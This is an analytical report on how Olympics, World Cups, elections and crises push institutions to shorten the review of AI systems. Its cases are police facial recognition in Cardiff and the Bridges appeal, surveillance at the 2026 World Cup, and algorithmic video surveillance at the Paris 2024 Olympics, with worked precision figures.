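# How Elections, Summits, Sporting Events and Crises Speed Up the Use of Immature AI

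## How a fixed date or an emergency changes the review of AI

Before a public body or a company uses an AI system, somebody usually checks it. Engineers test it, lawyers check whether the law permits it, outsiders may inspect it, and an official or a manager approves it. *Review* means all of these checks. They can take months or years, on the assumption that the launch will wait for the result.

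A *one-off event* has a fixed date or a sudden onset, and the people responsible cannot postpone it. Examples include a World Cup, an election whose date is set by law, a pandemic and a war. Under that pressure, the people responsible may turn to *relaxed review*, which means that they shorten the checks on an AI system, waive them, put them off until after deployment or replace them with a special rule. This may lead to *premature deployment*, the use of a system for a task before there is adequate evidence that it can do that task in the conditions of use. A *safeguard* is a rule, body or procedure meant to stop, limit, expose or reverse a bad deployment, and it "held" if it did at least one of these things under pressure.

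A tournament and a pandemic put different pressures on the review of AI. Olympic organisers usually know their date about seven years ahead, so if they run short of time for testing, they started too late. A health ministry facing a new virus had no date to plan around. Fixed dates can also move, as when the pandemic delayed the 2020 Tokyo Olympics until 2021. *Olympian Surveillance* (Hutchins and Andrejevic, 2021) describes how the Japanese company NEC responded to that delay. NEC had planned to check the faces of an estimated 300,000 accredited people at the Games. During the postponement, it combined the same technology with remote symptom tracking and the monitoring of social distance, which gave it a new market before the Games took place.

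### Fast and premature are different things

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the American public within a year of the outbreak under an emergency use authorization, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue in a declared emergency to allow the use of a medical product on less evidence than normal approval requires. Although the review was relaxed, the deployment was not premature, because trials with tens of thousands of volunteers had settled the main question, whether the vaccines prevented the disease, before the vaccination campaign began.

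A review can also be complete and still lack good evidence. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in its booster rockets, failed. The night before, engineers at the contractor had objected that the forecast cold might affect the seals, but NASA's managers went ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, worked through the agency's records and found that the controversial decisions about the boosters had followed its own procedures. NASA lacked good evidence about how the seals would perform at that temperature.

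Conditions of use matter just as much for software. Myrtille Picaud's *Major Events* (2023) gives the example of developers who train software to spot a gathering crowd on fairly sharp images, then connect it to street cameras with poorer resolution and bad light, where it may perform worse. Police in Tampa, Florida, had a similar problem when they tried out facial recognition on spectators at the 2001 Super Bowl. "We thought we were ready to use it," one officer said later, but the crowd and the stadium's architecture had been too much for the system.

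How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm waiting would do. A hospital that has run out of beds may reasonably accept a tool it would reject in a quiet year, particularly if a doctor can overrule it. A police force that wants to scan a fan zone has a weaker case, since officers managed fan zones before the software existed. The fair way to judge either decision is by what the people in charge knew at the time, so deploying a system nobody had checked was premature even if it happened to work.

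### How review gives way

Review gives way by roughly five routes, and some leave much more paper behind than others.

The most public change is a special law, in which parliament permits for the event something that was previously illegal or legally doubtful. Such laws often have a sunset clause, which ends the permission on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. France changed its law to allow AI-assisted cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics, despite what *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes as heavy contestation. A law at least gives opponents something to argue against, but Picaud thinks people accept such measures partly because they are promised a time limit.

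A waiver sets aside a requirement on one occasion but leaves the rule in force. The process can be orderly, as it was at NASA. After a 1985 flight returned with extensive O-ring damage, managers placed a formal constraint on further launches, which the booster project manager then waived before each remaining flight up to Challenger. Each waiver was signed and based on extra engineering analysis, but NASA did not change the seals.

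Under compressed testing, every step of the review still takes place, but each is reduced. For example, the trial runs for fewer days, the sample is smaller, or a system that will run at night is rehearsed in daylight. Outsiders will find this hard to spot because the file still contains a test report.

Reviewers can also approve a product first and evaluate it later, using the event itself as the trial. Emergency use authorizations work partly this way, and the same approach was available for AI models built to diagnose and triage COVID-19 patients. It works only if someone does the evaluation afterwards and someone can withdraw the product if the results are bad.

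Some deployments go through no procedure that the public could know about. In the covert Super Bowl trial, software compared faces in a crowd of about 71,000 with those of people who had outstanding warrants.

### False positives in a large crowd

Much of the AI used at one-off events searches a crowd for something rare. Live facial recognition, for instance, compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. A *false positive* is a wrong alert or match, and *precision* is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. When very few of the people scanned are on the list, a system can make very few mistakes per face and still have very low precision.

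Take an invented case. A hundred thousand people walk past a camera, and 10 of them are on the wanted list. The system finds 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, which sounds like an excellent record. But everybody else is 99,990 people, and 0.1% of them is about 100. The police therefore get about 109 alerts, of which 9 are right:

precision = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Fewer than one alert in ten points to a wanted person. The system tells faces apart equally well in each row below; only the size of the crowd changes.

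| People passing | Wanted people found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

Precision falls at a big event because most of the extra people are ordinary spectators. It would stay the same if the share of wanted people did, but there is no reason to expect a match with ten times the attendance to draw ten times as many fugitives. A longer wanted list would offset this only partly, if at all, because each passer-by would then have more faces to resemble. For half of the alerts to be right in the crowd of 100,000, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

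Low precision can be tolerable if an officer checks each alert and discards the obvious errors, since 109 alerts in a day may be manageable. But if each alert leads to a stop, the police stop about 100 innocent people to find nine people they are looking for.

A shortened test can also miss a high error rate. Suppose the police try the system on 1,000 volunteers, and it passes if it flags none of them by mistake. The system in the example, with its 0.1% error rate, would pass more than a third of the time. A system with three times that error rate would still pass about one time in twenty, and would then produce about 300 false positives in the crowd of 100,000.

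### Why institutions accept less review

Scholars have several explanations for what happens to ordinary rules around such events. Four are relevant to the cases here, and none was originally about AI.

*Securitization* comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the state claims a special right to use "whatever means are necessary" against it, and elites can easily use that right for their own purposes. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a summary of the theory, stresses that an audience has to accept the claim. Until then, the claim is only a "securitizing move", which may fail.

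If securitization explains relaxed review, officials should have described a grave threat before they relaxed the rules, and the rules should have stayed in place wherever parliament or the public did not believe them. The theory fits terrorism and pandemics well, but it fits a company's product launch badly because nobody claims that survival is at stake. Some critics of the theory also argue that certain threats, such as the climate crisis, are dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. A sincere and correct warning looks much like a cynical one in the record, so the theory can show how officials got an exception without showing that they were wrong to want it.

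Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, was more concerned with what remains after a crisis. In his account of the twentieth-century United States, government expanded abruptly in each great crisis, above all the world wars and the Depression, and then shrank, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He calls this the *ratchet*. People in an emergency want immediate action and have little patience for consultation. The new agencies and legal precedents remain when the emergency ends, and the public has got used to them. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that fellow economists looked for the ratchet only in public spending, when he also meant the scope and power of government. One of his examples is a generation of Americans who served in wartime government and went home with what a biographer he quotes calls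 "contacts, attitudes and beliefs" that shaped foreign policy for decades.

If the ratchet theory holds for AI, some permission, contract or habit will outlive the event. Testing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the event. Facial recognition improved a great deal during the 2010s, so greater use of it in a city after a tournament than before does not by itself demonstrate a ratchet. If the permission lapsed and the equipment was removed, that would count against the theory, although Higgs denies that a ratchet must occur in every case. His position is reasonable for a historian, but it makes the idea hard to refute.

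Giulianotti and Klauser (2010), in *Security Governance and Sport Mega-events*, make a similar point about sport. They use the term *security legacy* for security measures and effects that still matter after a sporting event ends. They list six kinds, including new laws, new policing practices and slum clearance, and call new technology the most obvious. In the build-up to the 1982 Commonwealth Games, Queensland banned gatherings of more than three people, and it did not fully repeal the legislation until 1991. In Britain, all the major football stadiums had closed-circuit cameras by the early 1990s, and most large urban centres followed. Hutchins and Andrejevic suggest that monitoring spreads this way because people tolerate it in a stadium when they would resist it in the street, and they get used to it there.

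The prediction is that technology brought in for an event will stay and move into everyday policing, perhaps even if it performed badly at the event. Tampa only partly supports this. The Super Bowl trial produced 19 possible matches and no arrest, yet the city council later approved facial recognition for an entertainment district after an officer from the stadium operation argued for it. Two years later the city abandoned it. "It didn't work," a police spokesman said. The examples in this literature also tend to be measures that lasted, because researchers have little to write about when equipment is removed after an event. The examples therefore cannot show how often the technology stays.

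Vaughan attributes the accident to the *normalization of deviance* inside NASA. When engineers found O-ring damage after a shuttle flight, they would treat it as a sign of danger, analyse it, judge the risk acceptable and set a numerical standard. When the next flight returned safely, that standard became a precedent, and over the years NASA accepted more and more damage. The presidential commission on the accident had blamed managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began with the same belief but concluded that the cause was conformity, because everyone at NASA, including the engineers, had come to see compromises over tight budgets and deadlines as normal. The pre-launch review also failed to catch the growing acceptance of damage. Thick packages of risk charts entered the review at the bottom tier and had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top.

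In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam had struck its wing at launch. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and the programme manager explained, "We were comfortable with it" (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* linked pressure to keep to the flight schedule with a growing acceptance of components that performed below specification, justified by the success of earlier flights.

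If this account is right, standards will slip in small steps across a series of events, with each step justified by the last event that passed without disaster, while the people involved sincerely believe they are following the rules. Researchers could test this by following a police force or supplier that takes the same system from one event to the next, but not by studying a single tournament. An uneventful tournament may do more damage than a botched one, because organisers will be tempted to treat it as strong evidence that the system is safe, when a safe outcome is only weak evidence if disasters are rare.

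A case may well fit more than one of these explanations, and none of them shows whether the event caused the deployment or was an occasion for something people already wanted. Dates can help distinguish the two. Picaud's notes from a meeting in February 2019, more than five years before the Paris Games, record a French security official speaking of the need to "find the legislative vector within the next 18 months" to test technologies such as facial recognition in real conditions. Five years is long enough for an ordinary review, but the official lacked a legal basis, and the Games were a reason to ask for one.

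## Facial recognition at football matches, from Cardiff 2017 to the 2026 World Cup

South Wales Police had less than five months to prepare the first use of facial recognition by a British force at a large sporting event. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, awarded funding for the project in January 2017. The force then had to choose a supplier, equip camera vans and train their staff before 3 June, when Real Madrid played Juventus in Cardiff in the final of the Champions League, European football's main club competition.

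Much is known about the project because the Home Office funded it on condition that outsiders evaluate it. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) draws on the system's records and on what a Cardiff University team observed in the vans. The force had applied for the money with the final in mind. It faced very large crowds and a risk of terrorism, and foreign teams would probably bring troublemakers whom British officers did not know by sight. Advance estimates put 170,000 football fans in the city, and more than 310,000 people were there on the day. But the application also listed uses that did not depend on a football match, such as body-worn cameras and a phone app. The force wanted the technology anyway, and the final determined when officers first used it.

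### How the system worked

The police bought NeoFace from NEC, the Japanese company that later planned to check faces at the Tokyo Olympics. The software looks for faces in each frame of video, measures the distances between facial features and turns them into a template, a mathematical description of the face. It compares this template with those from a *watchlist*, a set of photographs that the police load beforehand, and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. When a score reaches a *threshold* the police have set, an operator gets an alert with the two pictures. The operator decides whether they show the same person and, if so, sends officers to stop that person and check their identity.

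Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more wanted people go unnoticed. For the final, the force set it at 0.55, as NEC recommended.

The watchlist held about 1,200 images. A small number showed people the police considered a serious risk to public safety, and others showed people with past convictions or people who were merely of interest to them. The force also added some of its own officers to test the software, because it could know when an officer had been near a camera and should have triggered an alert.

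The force used facial recognition from four marked vans and at four fixed sites across the city, including the airport and the main railway station. An NEC engineer trained the operators in sessions of about three hours, which the evaluators found "quite basic". The force ran two test deployments before the week of the final.

### The result at the final

Over four days the system produced 2,632 alerts by the evaluators' count. Operators confirmed 78 of them, or 3%, and the police made one arrest. The force's own figures, which it released in 2018 after a journalist's freedom of information request, are 2,470 alerts and 173 correct matches. That leaves 2,297 wrong ones, and Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018) takes the same number from the force's website. (The exact share is 93%.)

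The two counts are inconsistent. The evaluators included 367 alerts for police officers on the watchlist, but excluding those leaves 2,265 alerts, not 2,470. Later reports of police data mix the two versions. Nation.Cymru gives 2,632 alerts with 173 correct, while Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives 2,554 incorrect alerts, which is consistent only with the evaluators' figure of 78 correct alerts. The difference hardly matters for judging the deployment, because precision was between 3% and 7%.

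The gaps in the record are more troubling. Operators wrote their decisions by hand in general-purpose logbooks, and some left the decision out. About 640 of the 2,632 alerts, almost a quarter, have no clear verdict, as calculated from the evaluators' totals. Nobody knows how many faces the cameras scanned, because the force only began counting them in November 2017. If each of the 310,000 people in the city had passed a camera exactly once, the false positive rate per face would have been below 1%.

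No one knows how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected. The police officers on the list should have helped to estimate this number, but operators judged 196 of the 367 alerts for officers to be wrong and recorded no decision on another 157.

When the figures came out, the force explained that this had been its first live deployment, that many watchlist pictures were poor and that the algorithm was an old one. The evaluators' data support the point about pictures. Just 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and for 13 of them the police had used photographs taken outside a custody suite, without controlled lighting or poses. Many of the people in the most frequently matched pictures were squinting, smiling or turning their heads. The evaluators also considered the threshold too low, and more than 1,600 alerts had scored 0.57 or less. The fact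 that this was the first deployment was a reason to test the system more beforehand.

The hardware also struggled. The force had ordered a system that could analyse up to 300 faces per second, but on the second day it halved that setting to reduce the load on the computers. Researchers saw the software freeze in dense crowds and once timed a 90-second delay between a match and its alert, long enough for the person to be streets away. One operator called it "operationally useless". NEC had advertised the product in its brochure as "proven to work in the real world", including in crowds and poor lighting, but neither test deployment had involved a crowd like the one at the final.

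So the deployment was premature, although the operators kept the harm fairly small. In the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, Chief Constable Matt Jukes said that officers "did not take action" and that nobody was wrongly arrested. But officers did stop some innocent people. At one deployment, they stopped a woman in her early twenties because the software had matched her with a woman of about 50. A man they stopped by mistake came back to the van to ask whether this would keep happening to him. Nation.Cymru reports that the force dispatched officers on wrong alerts hundreds of times in the first few years of use, and never in the most recent five.

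### What better pictures, thresholds and software achieved

After the final, the force restricted its watchlists to good custody photographs and raised the threshold. After the evaluators delivered an interim report on the final, NEC offered a new algorithm, which all the laptops had by November 2017. The evaluators' counts for the main events, excluding the police officers on later watchlists, are as follows.

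| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Confirmed correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, June 2017 | old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Four rugby matches, November–December 2017 | new | 0.57 | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Three rugby matches, February–March 2018 | new | 0.59 | 48 | 22 | 46% |

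The best result in the table came from the old algorithm, at a small festival in Porthcawl. Eighteen alerts are too few to prove much, and the crowd was far smaller. Still, better photographs and a higher threshold were available before the final and required no new software. The new algorithm also helped, particularly as daylight faded. At the boxing match, the two algorithms ran side by side on the same camera feeds, and the new one raised alerts that the old one missed.

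The 46% in the last row overstates precision because it counts every match that an operator judged correct. Seven of those 22 matches led officers to stop the wrong person. If the other 15 were all right, which cannot be confirmed from the logs, precision was 31%. Crowds also remained a problem. As spectators left the rugby match against Scotland in February 2018, one system stopped detecting any faces for 15 to 20 minutes.

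To measure how often the system missed faces, the evaluators put seven volunteers on a watchlist and had them walk past the cameras more than 90 times in all. The system recognised them on 76% to 81% of the walks, depending on whether one includes an odd result for people walking straight towards the camera. One volunteer was blinking and trying not to laugh in his watchlist photograph, and the system missed him half the time. The team also tested hats, scarves and false moustaches, but lacked the money to test whether the software worked equally well for people of different ethnicities.

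False positives kept falling steeply in later years, according to Biometric Update. The force used the cameras more than 150 times between 2017 and 2024, and its annual spending on them fell from £1.1 million to about £188,000.

### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had been near the cameras twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. With support from the civil liberties organisation Liberty, he challenged the whole pilot project, which had begun around the time of the final. By April 2019, police had deployed the cameras about 50 times and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. A lower court dismissed his claim in September 2019, but three Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed much of that decision in *R Bridges v CC South Wales* on 11 August 2020.

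The judges first looked at the legal basis. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The police relied on data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and their own local policies. The judges found that none of these gave clear guidance on where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left too much to the officers' discretion. The Cardiff researchers had encountered the same problem two years earlier, when the force did not tell them why particular people were on the watchlist for the final.

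The force's data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation must assess the risks of its data processing in advance, was also deficient. The force had assumed in it that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life, but the judges had just decided that they did.

The third failure concerned the equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider whether a policy might discriminate. The lower court had excused the force because nobody had suggested in April 2017 that the software might be biased. The appeal judges disagreed, saying the force had a duty to make reasonable enquiries itself and had not done so. They added that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex.

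Bridges lost on two other points. The first concerned a policy document under a 2018 law that was not yet in force when he passed the cameras. On the second, more important point, the judges held that the police's use of the system was proportionate, given its potentially great benefits and its minor impact on him. A critic might reply that they weighed the whole project's benefits against its impact on one passer-by, when the cameras had scanned hundreds of thousands of people.

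The ruling therefore did not ban live facial recognition. The judges declared what the police had got wrong, and the force, which did not appeal, could try again with clearer rules and better evidence. The ruling worked as a safeguard, but it came more than three years after the 2017 final.

### British law and practice in late 2026

South Wales Police brought the cameras back in April 2023. ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) quotes the force as saying that an independent evaluation of new trials had found no bias in the way it used them. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had done the testing, which provided the enquiry that the judges had found missing, six years after the match. The ruling may not explain the whole gap in use, because Nation.Cymru attributes the lack of deployments in 2021 to the pandemic. Peters's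 *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use* reports that the data protection regulator has since audited the force and given it a strong report.

Other forces have followed, and police in Britain now scan faces on ordinary shopping days, without a special event to justify it. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned their first deployment for 25 November in Bath, using equipment and expertise from South Wales. Police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 people the same month and recorded no matches, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of local reporting. The Metropolitan Police intend to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street in London in December, as relayed in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

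The law has moved more slowly, and EU limits on live facial recognition do not apply in Britain. Parliament's research office, POST, describes the present rules as a "patchwork", and a government consultation on consolidating them ended in February 2026. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the new rules are to be part of a Police Reform Bill that would cover law enforcement in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. On 25 November, a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including whether it delivers the benefits that forces expect.

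Liberty (2026) welcomed the plan for a law but said the safeguards should have been in place before police used the cameras on high streets. That criticism is hard to answer, since police had been using the system for almost nine years by then. The government can fairly say that the technology is far better than in 2017, though it improved after police had started using it in public.

### What the 2026 World Cup used, and where

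In 2018, FIFA, football's world governing body, chose the United States, Canada and Mexico to host the 2026 World Cup, which left eight years to prepare 16 venues. Ranking Digital Rights (2026), an organisation that assesses technology companies on human rights, identified at least 21 companies behind the surveillance technology in the host cities. It found no contract specific to the tournament for six of them, but police in those cities were already using their products.

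The facial recognition that fans were most likely to notice was voluntary. WIRED's *Soccer Fans, You're Being Watched* (2026) reports that the stadiums in Boston, Miami and Atlanta were introducing it or already had it. In Boston, registered fans could enter and buy things with their face instead of a ticket or a card. The World Cup did not bring the technology to Atlanta, where the stadium had worked with its supplier, Wicket, since a pilot in 2022. Ranking Digital Rights objects that fans who opted out typically faced slower queues, which makes the choice a little less free. Still, an error in such a system only sends a fan to another entrance, which is less serious than an error in a system like Cardiff's, where police may approach the wrong person.

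There is much less evidence that police used facial recognition to identify people. Police across the US host cities use Clearview AI, which searches a huge online database for faces that match a photograph, but Ranking Digital Rights found no World Cup contract for it. *The Silent World Cup Winners are the Companies Normalizing Surveillance* (dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri, 2026) points out that Kansas City planned to put cameras with facial recognition on its buses but did not have them ready for the tournament. The clearest case is the State of Mexico, next to the capital, where the government uses a network of 5,000 new cameras with biometric identification. Neither WIRED nor Ranking Digital Rights names a World Cup stadium where police compared the crowd with a watchlist, as they did in Cardiff. Ranking Digital Rights' claim that fans could not attend without being "biometrically identified"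 goes further than its own list of systems supports.

The robot dogs attracted attention out of proportion to their number. Two patrolled the broadcast centre in Dallas and two more went to the New York New Jersey Stadium. Boston Dynamics built them and the carmaker Hyundai branded them. According to the OECD's *Deployment of AI Robot Dogs for World Cup Security Raises Surveillance Concerns*, claims that the dogs recognised faces spread in viral videos, but the companies denied them.

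Far more money went to anti-drone equipment, which does not look for faces but does raise a privacy question about phones. Fortem Technologies supplied interceptors that catch drones in nets, and other companies supplied radar or systems that detect and neutralise drones. Many such systems disrupt or intercept the radio signals of control devices, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told WIRED that the public should know what phone data these systems might pick up.

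Lenovo, FIFA's technology partner, built detailed virtual copies of all 16 stadiums, with software that identified patterns in the crowd and was meant to predict where staff should step in. This system is closer to the algorithmic video surveillance used at the Paris Olympics than to facial recognition.

### Money, rules and results

In July 2025, less than a year before the first match, the US government announced its main grant, which gave the 11 American host cities $625 million for security. The amounts ranged from $32 million for Seattle to $74 million for Miami. The government made another $221 million available for defending against drones. Only Atlanta, Boston and Dallas disclosed some of what they planned to buy, including police drones and more cameras. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security added an office for "rapidly procuring" drone and anti-drone technology. The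 hosts had known the date for years, so they were rushed largely because the money came late.

Under a new FIFA rule for this tournament, each host city had to publish a human rights action plan, which FIFA's guidance suggested should cover surveillance and AI. FIFA later moved the deadline from March 2025 to August. By the beginning of April 2026, four of the 16 cities had published a plan, and Toronto's appeared on 8 June, days before the opening match. Only the plans from Boston, Toronto and Vancouver dealt explicitly with privacy. The summary of Atlanta's plan promised a review of facial recognition, but the full plan doesn't include one and mentions surveillance only in passing, in a section on the environment. Plans published after a city has signed its contracts can do little to influence what it buys.

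Vancouver went furthest. It assessed the privacy impact of its new cameras, shared the assessments with the provincial privacy commissioner, and promised to turn them on only for the event and decommission them afterwards. Boston has banned its government from using facial recognition, but its World Cup stadium is a private venue outside the city limits.

Weak oversight is common well beyond the host cities. In *AI surveillance is already here. Urban governance isn't*, Birch and Rodas report from their own survey that 88% of cities call ethics very important, but only 31% had a formal ethics review. They also report that 52% already used AI in some capacity and another 32% planned to. These adoption figures are easier to question than the gap in ethics review, since "AI in some capacity" could mean a chatbot for parking permits. The same article says that only 2% of the world's mayors actively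 deploy AI, so measured adoption evidently depends on how the question is worded. The survey did not specifically target World Cup hosts.

The organisers had a serious case for using AI. They expected more than five million spectators amid heightened concern about terrorism linked to the war in Iran, and the Department of Homeland Security told WIRED it was working "around the clock" to keep players, fans and communities safe. Birch and Rodas, who criticise the lack of oversight, also argue that AI can find lost children and redirect a crowd before a crush develops. Some companies complained that critics had grouped them with surveillance firms. Derq, which sells traffic cameras for Houston's roads, said its product cannot identify anybody by face or number plate, and dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri removed the company from their article.

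No organiser, agency or supplier at the 2026 World Cup, the largest ever held, is known to have published error rates for face entry, false-alarm counts for the crowd software, or results for the robot dogs and anti-drone systems. The public has more information about a smaller deployment at an Elvis festival in Porthcawl, which produced 18 alerts. France evaluated its Olympic cameras, and the Home Office made an independent study a condition of its grant for Cardiff. Ranking Digital Rights describes no such condition on the American grants.

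Much of the equipment will probably stay. The State of Mexico has confirmed it will keep its cameras, Kansas City's bus project is due to run for two years, and the drones and cameras that Atlanta and Dallas bought belong to their police departments. In Brazil, the police and the military still use equipment from the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. Vancouver is the only host city that set out in its plan when it would remove its cameras. Ranking Digital Rights published its findings in the week of the final, too early to check whether the city had removed them as planned.

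## Algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris 2024 Olympics

For the Paris 2024 Olympics, Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 allowed police and transport companies to try out *algorithmic video surveillance*. This software scans camera images for predefined events, such as an abandoned bag, without identifying anyone. The law set the permission to end on 31 March 2025, but Parliament has renewed it twice, and it now runs until 2030.

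The law also required an evaluation. Most of the figures on the trial come from the resulting report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included four parliamentarians, a judge, computer scientists and lawyers. The organisations that used the software also had seats: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the city of Cannes and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. These organisations supplied most of the figures, but committee members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games and talked to the operators.

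### A law for something cities were already buying

Nice, Marseille and other cities had bought algorithmic video surveillance software before 2023, and both SNCF and RATP had programmes to develop it. The legal basis for using it was doubtful. In July 2022 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, concluded that only a specific law could authorise the police to analyse street images in this way. The government had already drafted a provision in 2021 for a general bill on internal security. Crowd trouble at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022 then led a government report and a Senate inquiry to recommend a legal framework in time for the Games. The committee also lists encouraging French industry among the aims. The Olympics therefore gave officials a bill that could include the measure, as one of them had hoped in 2019.

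Article 10 covered sports, leisure and cultural events whose size or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Users could run the software on cameras in and around the venue and on the public transport serving it. A decree of August 2023 listed the eight things it could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fire.

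Facial recognition and every other use of biometric data remained banned, and users could not connect the software to other files on people. The software could only draw an operator's attention to a camera. A person then had to decide whether anything was wrong, and nobody could base a prosecution or any other decision about an individual on an alert alone. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for no more than a month, and users had to inform the public.

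More than sixty deputies challenged nine of the law's articles before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*, 2023). The Council accepted Article 10 because of the limits just described, with one reservation. Under the text, a prefect "may" end an authorisation on seeing that the grounds for it have disappeared. The Council held that, to respect privacy, the prefect must then end it at once.

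The law also led SNCF and RATP to cancel tests planned for 2024 in a European research programme. The software traced the owner of an abandoned bag by features such as the colour of their clothes, which Article 10 did not permit. However, the committee heard that some local authorities were still using unauthorised systems, and the department of Loire-Atlantique went to court to defend the one it had installed on the Saint-Nazaire bridge.

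### Calibration against the clock

Suppliers train this kind of software in advance on many short video clips, each labelled according to whether it shows, for instance, a fall. The interior ministry ruled out products that keep learning from the cameras they are connected to, so how well the software works after installation depends heavily on *calibration*, the adjustment of the software to each camera.

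For each camera, a technician chooses what the software should detect, draws one or more polygons on the image to mark where, and sets the thresholds. For overcrowding, the threshold might be more than ten people in the zone, at a density above five per square metre. For an abandoned bag, it might be one minute with nobody beside it. The technician also sets a minimum wait between two alerts from the same camera for the same reason. RATP had this wait cut to 30 seconds because its stations were so busy that a longer one might have hidden something important.

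Each of these choices can go wrong. A camera flattens depth, so the head and chest of a passenger standing safely on a platform may overlap the tracks in the image and trigger a false alert in a zone drawn around them. If somebody knocks the camera, the zone no longer covers the right place. Rain, darkness and new furniture also change the image. The users found they needed several rounds of adjustment, in varied conditions, to get good results.

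The government had little time to prepare the surveillance software for the Games. It issued its two decrees in August and October 2023 and chose the suppliers in December, after the national metrology laboratory had tested five competing products on images the interior ministry had prepared. To save time, the ministry bought the software for all users through a single national contract. Because of how it divided the contract, Wintics supplied all three users in the Paris region. Videtics supplied only Cannes, and a third winner, ChapsVision, supplied no one. The first calibration at a real event was at a Depeche Mode concert on 3 March 2024, less than five months before the opening ceremony.

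Some of the rules that protected the public also hindered testing. Since the law allowed the software only for particular events, users could not leave it running for months while they adjusted it. The police calibrated it at concerts and trade fairs, in less than three days each time. SNCF took almost two weeks to calibrate it before each of its early events, and RATP took ten days before the Olympics. An interior ministry official had to supervise the work. RATP considered testing crowd detection in a closed station, with its own staff as the crowd, but dropped the idea because it was unsure whether this was legal.

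Most of the calibration before the Games took place in fine weather. When heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, users had to turn some cameras off temporarily. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and furniture that had been absent during calibration set off alerts for abandoned objects. The suppliers improved their algorithms after the early trials, but the compressed testing schedule left users time to install only part of the updates before the Olympics. The law had required a test phase in conditions similar to those of real use, followed by a validation report. The Comité d'évaluation nevertheless found that results in stations and streets differed from those in the laboratory.

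Cannes fared worst. Before the film festival in May 2024, the city had four days to calibrate 17 cameras. Over the 13 days of the festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, about two a minute around the clock, and each shift had only one municipal police officer to handle them. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and no alarm required anyone to go to the scene. The officers found the system unsustainable, even "discouraging".

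The city got better results later in the year, when it used lower, better-placed cameras and higher thresholds, and Videtics provided an on-call technician. Officers reported fewer false alerts and came to view the software more favourably. However, during the Nice–Cannes marathon the wrong-way detection worked in reverse, and Videtics did not fix it before the race ended. At the Christmas market, a weapon alert sent officers to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana won at a stall.

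### Good at intrusion, poor at bags, useless for fires

The four users ran the software at 33 events between April and December 2024. At its peak it covered about 70 places and 800 cameras, and the whole trial cost roughly €0.9 million. RATP's counts for the Olympics allow the clearest comparison between tasks. In the table, "relevant" means RATP judged that the alert mattered for its security work, and both percentages are shares of all alerts.

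| Task (Paris metro, Olympics) | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Relevant alerts | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 | 0.7% |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 | 1.0% |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 | 0.3% |
| All three | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 | 0.7% |

Three-quarters of the alerts were correct, a far better rate than at the Cardiff final in 2017, although the task was easier because the software did not have to distinguish faces. But only about one alert in 150 mattered. For example, a correct intrusion alert in a metro tunnel often means that the software has detected an RATP employee at work, which is of no use to the operator.

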